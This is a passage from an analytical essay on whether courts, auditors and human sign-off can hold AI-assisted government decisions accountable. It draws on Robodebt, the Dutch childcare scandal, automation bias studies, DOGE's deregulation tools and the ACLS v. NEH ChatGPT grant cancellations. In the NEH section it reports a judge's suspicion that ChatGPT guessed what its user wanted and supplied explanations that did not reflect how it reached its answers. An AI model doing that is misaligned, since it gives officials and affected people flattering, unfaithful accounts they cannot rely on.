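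|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the system decided | Averaged income and claimed the difference as a debt | Fraud criteria and risk scores singled out parents | Turned discrepancies in records into fraud findings | Put people into groups that set their hours |
| What staff did | Did not have to prove an overpayment | Examined files, stopped payments, demanded full repayment | Nothing, when the finding was automatic | Lost the discretion to set hours |
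| People harmed | About 433,000 received unlawful claims | Tens of thousands of parents, plus their children | About 40,000 wrongly accused | Nearly half of more than 8,000 recipients |
| Early outside warning | Public criticism by the end of 2016 | Ombudsman, August 2017 | Lawsuits, 2015 | Federal lawsuit, 2016 |
| Who forced the correction | Legal aid lawyers | Journalists, members of parliament, parents | Claimants' lawyers | Legal aid lawyers, in part |
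| Time until it stopped | 4 years 4 months | About 7 years, counting from 2012 | 22 months | 28 months to the court's ban, then restored |
| Compensation | Payments due until 2028 | Still in dispute in 2026 | Approved in January 2024 | Claimants mainly sought to restore their hours |

### Where the time went

In Australia and Michigan, silence counted against the citizen. Someone who had moved house, lost old payslips or not understood the letter ended up with a debt or a fraud finding based only on the original discrepancy. This saves an agency a lot of work, but it also hides mistakes, because a person who gives up and pays looks much the same in the accounts as one who owed the money.

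The people who did challenge their debts often won only for themselves. When the department lost in the tribunal, it lost a single debt, and hardly anybody else heard of the decision. Dropping a debt before a hearing had a similar effect, because the claimant had what she had asked for and the court had less reason to rule on the practice. By giving up one debt, the department reduced the risk of a ruling that could have ended the whole scheme.

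A debt of A$2,754 is serious for someone on benefits, but it would pay for very little of a barrister's time. The cases that led to change therefore depended on publicly funded lawyers or on firms willing to take a financial risk. Justice Murphy thought the Australian class action could go ahead only because the claimants' lawyers worked without a guaranteed fee and promised to cover the other side's costs if they lost. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider legal aid's public role in such cases when funding it.

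Technical opacity had little to do with these delays. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, which is easy to understand, and government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme started. It lasted because officials withheld the legal advice from people who would have acted on it, and because the department ignored the tribunal. In Michigan, most of the delay after 2015 came from the state's defence of the lawsuit. Dutch officials could not see what had gone into the model's assessments, which must have made individual decisions harder to dispute, but everybody involved could understand a demand to repay everything.

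The Arkansas case comes closest to a failure of understanding, since the people in charge could not explain the calculation. Yet the claimants' side found errors in it, so someone with access and a reason to look could understand the algorithm. The agency had bought a system that its own staff were not competent to check. That is easier to fix than opacity, at least in principle, because an agency can hire people who understand the system or refuse to buy one that it can't test.

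The royal commission's 57 recommendations mostly fit this diagnosis. They include publishing important tribunal decisions, legally requiring agencies to assist the Ombudsman, and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. These measures would make another Robodebt harder to hide, but would help less with a system that experts could not interpret even with access.

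### Simple systems and newer ones

A pessimist could argue from these cases that if a one-sentence rule went uncorrected for more than four years, a language model's mistakes might last much longer. A student who received a Robodebt letter knew what she had earned and when, so she could see that the figures were wrong even if she couldn't prove it. But the woman in the invented benefits office can't tell that a summary left out her specialist's letter.

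Robodebt also depended on a single rule, and once the government conceded that the rule was unlawful, every debt based on it was in doubt. If an AI system leaves something different out of each file, there may be no single rule to challenge. The office could correct the claimant's file, promise to improve the summaries and carry on. To show a pattern, her lawyers would need a sample of other people's files, all of which the office would hold.

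The Australian case, however, supports Coglianese and Lai's view that a fault in a shared system can be easier to correct. The department could identify the debts based on averaging and refund them. By the time of the 2021 judgment, it had refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had collected, or about 94 percent.

The Dutch government has had much more trouble, partly because it did not trust its own files. When compensation began, officials assumed that their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received one. NL Times (2026) reports press findings that some 20,000 parents may have wrongly received compensation as a result. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but said it could not reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. An office that discards its AI summaries could similarly learn that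 the system had omitted evidence for years, but be unable to identify the people whose evidence was left out.

The four cases are also a poor sample for estimating how often correction fails. They are famous because somebody discovered them, so they exclude any system that still takes money from people unnoticed, which makes democratic control look better than it is. They also exclude systems that a competent official fixed in the first month, because nobody holds an inquiry into those, and this makes control look worse. The cases also don't show that comparable mistakes by people would have ended sooner, and officials did much of the work in the Dutch scandal, which lasted longest.

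### Late correction

An optimist can fairly say that every institution here had to answer for what it did. Australia and Michigan abandoned the practices and paid compensation, and an official inquiry in Australia eventually established who had misled whom. The Dutch parliament investigated its own part in the scandal, and even Arkansas had to defend its formula in public. None of these cases shows an institution escaping democratic control permanently.

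By the time these systems were corrected, much of the harm was arguably beyond repair. Of 722 Dutch families who asked for help after their children were removed from home, only 30 had been granted extended visiting rights by early 2024, and in 23 cases the children were back home. Justice Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt claims and thought no sum of money could adequately compensate for the suffering.

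The pessimistic view is stronger, mainly because the safeguards that failed were the ordinary ones a minister would cite when asked whether a new system was safe. The Australian Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after an official misled him, the tribunal repeatedly ruled against it without changing the wider scheme, and the Dutch courts upheld the rule that was ruining people. In Australia, a legal aid office succeeded by continuing its second case after the government had wiped the debt. The full story came out only because voters changed the government in 2022 and the new one set up a royal commission. Without the commission, the official account of Robodebt might still be that nobody had known it was unlawful.

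## Whether human sign-off keeps a decision answerable

Governments could use Robodebt and Michigan's fraud detector to accuse people without any official having to establish that the accusation was true. An obvious remedy is to make an official approve every decision, and governments that use newer AI systems nearly always promise this. Approval may mean that the official worked through the evidence and reached a conclusion, or only that the official signed the decision.

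### The human-involvement minimum

American law already requires officials to do some of the thinking, at least when agencies make general rules, according to Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. The two work at Governing for Impact, a legal advocacy group. They read the Administrative Procedure Act as setting a minimum of substantive human involvement, which they derive from several existing duties:

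- An agency that relies on a mathematical model has to explain its assumptions and defend its method against challenges. By the same logic, officials who use a language model should have to say how they chose it, what they asked it, how they checked its answers and why they trust them.
- Agencies owe the public reasoned decision-making. Ascher and Lewis think Congress expected them to actually reason through the problem, which nobody does by approving a finished text.
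- Officials must consider significant public comments. A federal appeals court has said that dependence on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach this duty, and a model's summary could be skewed too.
- Officials may not start with an unalterably closed mind. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has proved this about a person, but they point out that a prompt can leave a model unable to question its premises.

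The main difficulty with Ascher and Lewis's reading is the judicial restraint that Coglianese and Lehr rely on. If the record contains good reasons, a judge may never ask who thought of them. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) describes the arguments against rubber-stamping as reasonable but untested.

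Human involvement was also never as thorough as the doctrine suggests. According to an essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, agencies largely finish their rules before they invite comments, and often hire contractors to read and summarise the comments. Companies and campaign groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. This makes it hard to object to an AI summary just because no official read every comment, but it doesn't justify letting the model choose the policy as well.

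Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants agencies to keep AI out of rulemaking. One reason, given by Skerry (2026) in *Don't Believe the Hype*, is that writing a rule involves moral choices, such as how much clean air is worth when nobody can put a price on it. Skerry also doubts that AI would save time if officials checked its work properly. They would have to verify each item the model relied on and look for important evidence it had missed, which would probably take longer than having experts compile the record themselves. Because the government already uses AI in rulemaking, Public Citizen accepts thorough human verification as a fallback.

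Nobody seems to have measured whether Skerry is right about the time. Caputo assumes the opposite, that checking an answer usually takes less work than producing one. Each could be right about a different kind of mistake. An official can check a citation in a minute by opening the document. But the official has to know the relevant studies or read the record to discover that a draft ignores one, and by then has done much of the work the model was supposed to save.

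### Two plans for writing rules quickly

The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Google's Gemini shows how little human involvement officials may have in mind. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter had told more than 100 employees at a demonstration that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that the text of the rule was missing. Another employee understood that the staff's job would be to proofread.

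The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a proposal could be ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department wanted rules that were "good enough," not perfect or even very good. The department writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch a bad draft. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) says the administration is working against itself by shrinking agencies while giving them ambitious regulatory goals.

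It is unclear how far the plan has gone. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. A technology official elsewhere in the administration dismissed the department's claim to be leading the way as "very much a marketing thing". DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) now requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that the department uses in a final document. Careful proofreading could arguably satisfy this requirement, so it may be weaker than the human-involvement minimum it resembles. Under the policy, prompts and outputs are also deleted after seven days, except for anything staff must save elsewhere as an official record. If nobody saves the model's draft, outsiders can't compare it with the final text to see what the reviewer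 changed.

The other plan came from DOGE, the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk led. In the summer of 2025 it proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

The legal group Democracy Forward used freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents from the housing department, HUD, that show what such a review would involve. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) guides staff in reviewing the output of a tool that recommends which regulations to delete. It tells them that they are in full control, but also that elimination is the default. A reviewer who agrees with the tool only has to select "agree". A reviewer who wants to save a provision that the tool would delete should write three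 or four sentences of justification, but one sentence is enough to delete a provision that the tool would keep. A tired reviewer with no strong opinion would therefore repeal the rule. Some of the tool's criteria are also plainly political, such as whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its public benefits.

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes slides with an estimate that staff using the tool could handle more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, which is less than a tenth of a second per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that analyzing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue relatively quickly.

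By early 2026 the large number of repeals people expected had not happened, and Ascher and Lewis wrote that the fate of DOGE's proposal was unknown. FedScoop found that the documents don't show whether HUD wrote or repealed any rule on the tool's advice, and the department's public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool. *FAR from the APA*, an essay by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, says that DOGE ran more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations through the tool, and that the tool reportedly wrote all of the deregulatory proposals at the federal consumer finance agency. More cautious uses are easier to confirm. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that several agencies are using or testing AI, mainly to manage public comments.

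Even DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work, so the extreme version of these plans may never reach a court. Courts are more likely to face a case in which an official read the draft and made a few changes. The human-involvement minimum gives much less guidance in such a case.

### What reviewers catch

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two errors a reviewer can make when a machine is wrong: following its bad advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simple flight simulator. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59 percent of the time, while students with the same instruments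 but no aid noticed it 97 percent of the time. The caseworker in the invented benefits office who never opens the specialist's letter makes an omission error.

Many laws assume that officials do better than this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand that oversight be "meaningful". He concludes from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for it. He would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and have the public review that evidence before the system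 is used.

Experiments on government decisions have produced more mixed results than Green's conclusion would suggest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three studies in the Netherlands in which people made a personnel decision with the help of a prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, even when other evidence contradicted the prediction. The second, with 904, found the same, but people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source.

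The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade. Their results also don't show that officials catch an algorithm's mistakes, because someone who trusts it as much as they would a human expert may still trust it too much.

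Studies of generative AI give more reason to worry. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Doctors who got only sound advice scored about 85 percent, and those who got some bad advice scored about 73 percent.

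Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after its mistakes. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved performance but didn't remove the effect.

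Puzzles and written cases differ from work in a benefits office, where staff see the same kind of file every day and might learn a system's weaknesses. But oversight could also be worse in an office than in the laboratory. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Some had to correct each error they flagged, and this extra work led them to accept more wrong suggestions. HUD's guide gives its reviewers the same incentive by asking anyone who wants to keep a rule to write several sentences.

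### When review adds mistakes

Reviewers also overturn correct recommendations, and a fairly accurate system gives them many more chances to do this than to catch an error. Suppose a benefits system makes recommendations in 10,000 cases and gets 500 (5 percent) wrong. Reviewers correct 150 of these errors (30 percent) and miss 350. They also overturn 2 percent of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which creates 190 new errors. The office ends up with 540 wrong decisions, 40 more than if it had followed the system every time.

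The rates are invented, but they show how the value of review depends on the system's error rate. If the system erred in 10 percent of cases, the same reviewers would reduce 1,000 errors to 880. They stop being useful when the system's error rate falls below 6.25 percent, because too few mistakes are left to catch. An office that installs a better model without improving its review could therefore make a helpful safeguard harmful, and nobody would notice without measuring both kinds of mistake.

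A simple count also treats all errors as equal. If the reviewers mostly reversed wrongful refusals, and mostly erred by giving money to people who narrowly failed to qualify, many citizens would prefer the 540 errors. Apart from its effect on accuracy, review can make decisions answerable. When a caseworker overturns a sound recommendation, they can explain the choice to a supervisor. But in the 350 cases that the reviewers missed, the person who signed may have no reasons to give.

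### Blame without control

An official's signature can also direct blame at the wrong person, making the official what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone." After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company. The driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, had been looking at her phone and bore some of the blame. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which was to watch a machine for hours when it seldom needs help.

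The benefits office could reach a similar result even if everyone told the truth. When the missing letter comes to light, the minister says guidance tells caseworkers to read the whole file. The vendor says its product only advises. The caseworker, whose name is the only one on the refusal, says he had four minutes and the summary looked complete.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* explains why making officials sign work they can't check is unfair to them as well as useless to the public. Civil servants traditionally accept narrow limits on their discretion, and in return they carry little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. An official in this position is still bound by the limits but loses the protection from blame. The paper uses the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between people and machines,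 and argues that these sinks result from choices about the technology and the organisation. It would require that people who work with an AI system be able to verify that it is functioning correctly.

Agencies often buy AI systems on terms that make this difficult. Goodwin and Salem explain that the US government usually buys AI under rules meant for ordinary commercial goods, which give it roughly the same rights as any other customer. Under those rules, the government generally can't force a vendor to reveal how it trained a model. Goodwin and Salem recommend negotiated contracts instead. Disclosure would help the agency's technical staff look for biases, but the caseworker needs something simpler, the original file and enough time to read it.

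Whoever decided on four minutes is therefore at least as responsible as the caseworker. If a legislative committee accepts the caseworker's name as the answer to who was responsible, it will question the person who knew least about the system and never ask about the staffing decision that made the mistake likely.

### What the law counts as involvement

EU law restricts decisions made solely by automated means, which gives organisations a motive to put a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued it only produced the score and the bank made the decision.

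The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank that made the final decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, denied having decided anything.

A benefits office might fall under the same reasoning if its caseworkers nearly always follow the system. But the case concerned two separate companies, and the court didn't say how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a bad enough score almost always led to refusal, so an office whose decisions follow the system less closely could argue that its staff really decide. European data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence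 to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which a caseworker who has seen only a summary has not done.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many that assess eligibility for public benefits, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

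These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for benefits systems until 2 December 2027. Awareness may also achieve little, given that the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had received 20 hours of AI training. The Act also exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task, as long as they don't profile people. A vendor could claim that a tool that only summarises files is preparatory, even though an omission from the summary can decide the case.

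Canadian courts have given an official's signature much more weight. In 2018, the immigration department introduced Chinook, a tool that displays visa applications in a spreadsheet so that officers can work through many at once, and helps them write their notes. The department says Chinook isn't AI. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant argued that software had in effect refused him a work permit. The Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. It reviewed whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of whether AI had played a part, and upheld the refusal. In *Raja v. Canada*, later that year, the court expected applicants to show how Chinook had made the process unfair.

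This is a defensible way to review a decision, and it is close to what Coglianese and Lehr recommend. The court would still set aside an unreasonable refusal. But once the officer had signed, it had little reason to ask what Chinook had shown him, how long he had looked at it or how many other applications he refused that morning. The applicant could not easily prove any of this because he had seen only the result. The EU's court was answering a different legal question, but it did consider what the decision depended on, beyond who had formally made it.

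### Signs of real review

An agency could settle much of this argument with figures it can collect itself, though none is reliable alone and some are easy to misread.

- **How often reviewers disagree with the system.** In the worked example they overturn 340 of 10,000 recommendations, or 3.4 percent. This might reassure an auditor, although 190 of the 340 changes are mistakes. A rate near zero looks suspicious, but a nearly perfect system would produce one even with excellent reviewers. The rate means something only next to an estimate of how often the system is wrong.
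- **Time per case.** If a file takes fifteen minutes to read and the typical caseworker signs after four, nobody has read it. It is also worth comparing long files with short ones. If both take four minutes, the caseworkers are probably reading only the summaries.
- **Which documents they open.** A log could show whether anyone opened the specialist's letter before signing. It can't show that the person read it.
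- **How many planted errors they find.** The office mixes in test files with known faults and counts how many the reviewers catch, removing the files before any decision goes out. With 100 planted errors, a result of 30 means that the true rate is probably between 21 and 39 percent. The faults have to resemble real ones, and should include missing evidence as well as false statements.
- **What they decide without advice.** For a random sample, reviewers record their own decision before they see the recommendation. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice did more damage to people's judgements of criminal defendants when they saw it first. If an office's reviewers often reach a different result on their own but almost never disagree once they have seen the advice, they are deferring to it.

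Planted errors are the best of these measures because they directly test whether reviewers notice mistakes. The worst use of such figures would be to set a target for overrides, since staff could meet it by overturning sound decisions at random. Planted-error tests could also help hold managers responsible for the time limits they set. If caseworkers found 30 percent of planted errors when given four minutes and 70 percent when given fifteen, a manager who kept the four-minute limit would have to explain why.

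## What courts can obtain and review

An agency could collect all of these figures and never show them to anyone. A court can order it to open its files and make its officials answer questions under oath, which no claimant or journalist can do. But a court acts only when somebody sues. That person has to learn that something went wrong, show that it harmed them, and keep the case going long enough to see the evidence. The judge then has to assess the agency's reasons and, if they are inadequate, find a remedy that does more than correct one decision. An American lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants, *ACLS v. NEH*, went through all of these stages in about a year.

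### Finding out and getting into court

In the first three days of April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Recipients got a form letter over the name of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald. The letter said the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and it didn't mention AI. Scholarly societies, a writers' association and individual grant holders sued in May. Government Executive reports that officials' use of ChatGPT came to light only because of the lawsuit. The judge didn't know about it when she temporarily protected the grants that summer.

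These plaintiffs had good reason to be suspicious because over a thousand people had received nearly identical letters within days. The woman in the hypothetical benefits office has one ordinary refusal and has probably never met anyone else whose file the system summarised badly.

American plaintiffs also need standing, which means a concrete injury of their own. The grant holders had lost money, and the societies could sue on behalf of members who had. But the judge dismissed their claims about closed programmes and staff cuts at the agency, partly for lack of standing. The claimant would have standing to challenge the refusal of her own claim. To challenge the office's summaries in general, a campaign group would first have to find someone whose evidence the system had left out, and the people affected don't know that this happened to them.

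Other countries make this stage easier. Dutch law lets associations sue to protect a public interest. In Spain, anyone can ask the state for information and go to court if it refuses, even if they have suffered no harm.

### From 27 documents to 3,700

The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the administrative record, none of which showed who had chosen the grants or by what criteria. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), McMahon, the federal judge in Manhattan who heard the case, recounts ordering the government to complete the record and allowing the plaintiffs to question witnesses. About 3,700 more documents followed. She concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had misled the court by presenting the first set as complete.

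The new evidence showed that two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had run the process. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox looked for more grants to cancel by giving ChatGPT each project's short description with a standard question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation.

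Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it understood the term. He and Cavanaugh had not read any of the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's proposed "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton, for old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, because the project "focuses on veterans".

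McDonald, whose name was on the letters, testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used. He thought some of its explanations made no sense. Before the cancellations, he had asked DOGE to spare projects with no real connection to DEI, but had added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then typed his signature and sent the letters from addresses outside the agency's email system. McMahon called his name a "fig leaf". Canadian judges have mostly taken a visa officer's signature at face value, but McMahon had sworn testimony and internal emails about whether McDonald's signature reflected his own decision.

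Using ChatGPT left better evidence than two men skimming a list would have. Fox's spreadsheet recorded an answer and a stated reason for every project, so the judge could compare the two groups of veterans. She also suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what its user wanted and supplied reasons to fit. If so, the explanations didn't reflect how it reached its answers, but this hardly mattered once Fox had copied them into the lists he used to cancel grants. The case gives some support to Coglianese and Lai's view that automation can make decisions easier to examine. However, it took a court order to get the spreadsheet, which the plaintiffs have since published along with videos of the testimony.

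### Blaming the machine

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, reasoning that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox had called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon added that courts punish lawyers who file briefs full of invented citations, even though those lawyers could make the same excuse.

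Other judges may find this part of the ruling the most useful because it holds an agency responsible even when both an official and a model contributed to a decision. It does not necessarily identify which person is responsible.

She struck down the cancellations on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** A government that pays for private scholarship may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the views it associates with a project, or with the previous administration that approved it.
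- **Equal protection.** DOGE had treated race, religion and sex as reasons to cancel a grant.
- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to the agency's chair, and DOGE had none.

None of these depends on AI. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and cancelling grants on that basis would have been just as unlawful. McMahon didn't decide whether the cancellations broke the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent Supreme Court orders suggest that such claims about grants may belong in another court. Her judgment therefore doesn't settle whether an agency that relies on a chatbot's answers has engaged in reasoned decision-making, the question a court would most likely have to decide about the benefits office.

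McMahon certified the grant holders as a class, so one judgment applied to all of them. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify every recipient, and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay. As Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* explains, she had already said in 2025 that such an order would have to come from the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. She also did not restrict how officials may use ChatGPT, so the government could put a similar question to it about something other than these grants, with no more testing than before.

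By June 2026 the agency had begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The day after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). The scholarly societies have themselves appealed McMahon's dismissal of their claims about closed offices and programmes. ACLS (2026), the federation of scholarly organisations that led the case, reports that the appeals court scheduled a hearing for 29 May. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a separate dispute about cancelled research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, but such a refusal doesn't bind other courts.

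### Seven years for a program's source code

Spain uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets a voucher meant to relieve energy poverty. The program checks applications automatically and gives no reasons for refusals. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish group that investigates public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for the program's source code. The ministry didn't reply. In February 2019 the national transparency council granted access to technical documents and test results, but not the code. Two courts then ruled against Civio, in 2021 and 2024.

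The government defended keeping the code secret mainly on grounds of intellectual property and security. A ministry official warned that outsiders with the code might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency or access applicants' personal data. An expert from the national cryptology centre said that publishing any source code creates vulnerabilities. The government also cited several other legal grounds, including economic and monetary policy, without explaining how they applied.

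In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. By Civio's account, the judges accepted that disclosure can carry risks but held that courts must weigh them against the public interest in each case. The lower courts had simply believed the experts. If the cryptologist's argument were enough, nobody could ever obtain the code of any government program. The judges pointed out that engineers can usually foresee security risks and design for them, and that outside scrutiny may reveal weaknesses officials have missed. The copyright argument was weak because the state owned BOSCO and had no plans to sell it. The code was separate from the applicants' data, so the government could release it without the data.

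The court gave particular weight to what it called a "multiplier effect". A mistake in the code can deny the voucher to thousands of applicants, while an official who misreads a form harms one. The court also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

Civio thinks the ruling applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. A government could argue that it doesn't cover an AI-assisted benefits office, for at least two reasons. The court stressed that BOSCO belongs to the state and that it makes the decision itself instead of supporting an official. A benefits office might rent its language model from a company and have a caseworker sign every refusal. The signature would be a poor reason for secrecy if caseworkers nearly always agreed with the model, but the claimant would first have to prove that they did.

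It is unclear whether the ministry has complied. Civio's announcement of its victory doesn't mention a handover, and neither does *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, Civio's later notice introducing an English translation of the judgment.

### Who loses when the model stays secret

Courts sometimes have to rule without ever seeing how a system works. Two well-known judgments did so with opposite results.

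In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union federation had sued. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also gave the judges no way to verify its description of the system. The judges held this against the government and found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check how the system reached its results and people could not know that it had flagged them. The government did not appeal.

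Wisconsin's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report whose COMPAS scores rated him a high risk. The company that makes COMPAS treated its weighting of factors as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score he couldn't examine. The court replied that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It allowed courts to keep using COMPAS as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and the report carried written warnings about COMPAS's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

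The warnings were an improvement, but a judge who reads that a tool may be unreliable still can't tell whether a particular score is wrong. Loomis had a chance to check his answers, but doing so couldn't establish whether the program weighed them sensibly.

The comparison is rough because the two courts applied different laws to different questions. But the Dutch approach gives a government a reason to disclose, because it may have to stop using the whole system if it doesn't. Under *Loomis*, an agency that buys a secret model can keep using it as long as it can cite enough other evidence.

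### A right to an explanation

In Europe a person can sometimes demand an explanation of an automated decision before suing. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice described what this information must contain in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit poorly.

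The court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. A country may not adopt a rule that trade secrets always take priority.

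The judges asked what the company *actually* applied, and so required something close to a faithful explanation. They also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote consider such counterfactual explanations a poor way to detect errors.

This right covers decisions that are automated in the legal sense, which since the SCHUFA judgment can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the decision. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A good answer would be that a model had summarised the claimant's file and the caseworker had relied on the summary.

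She probably can't use Article 86 until 2 December 2027. Its own starting date was 2 August 2026, and the EU's postponement of the rules on high-risk systems doesn't mention it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that put benefits systems in that category now start on the later date. Even then, the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks might exclude the office's tool.

### Justifying a language model

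American law has no general right of this kind, but agencies must defend the mathematical models they rely on. Ascher and Lewis would extend that duty to language models. Courts require a model to bear a rational relationship to the facts, though they don't expect it to be perfect. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court sent part of an air-pollution rule back to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's model had projected less fuel use at power stations in 2007 than some states had already recorded in 1998, and the agency had not explained why the projection was credible.

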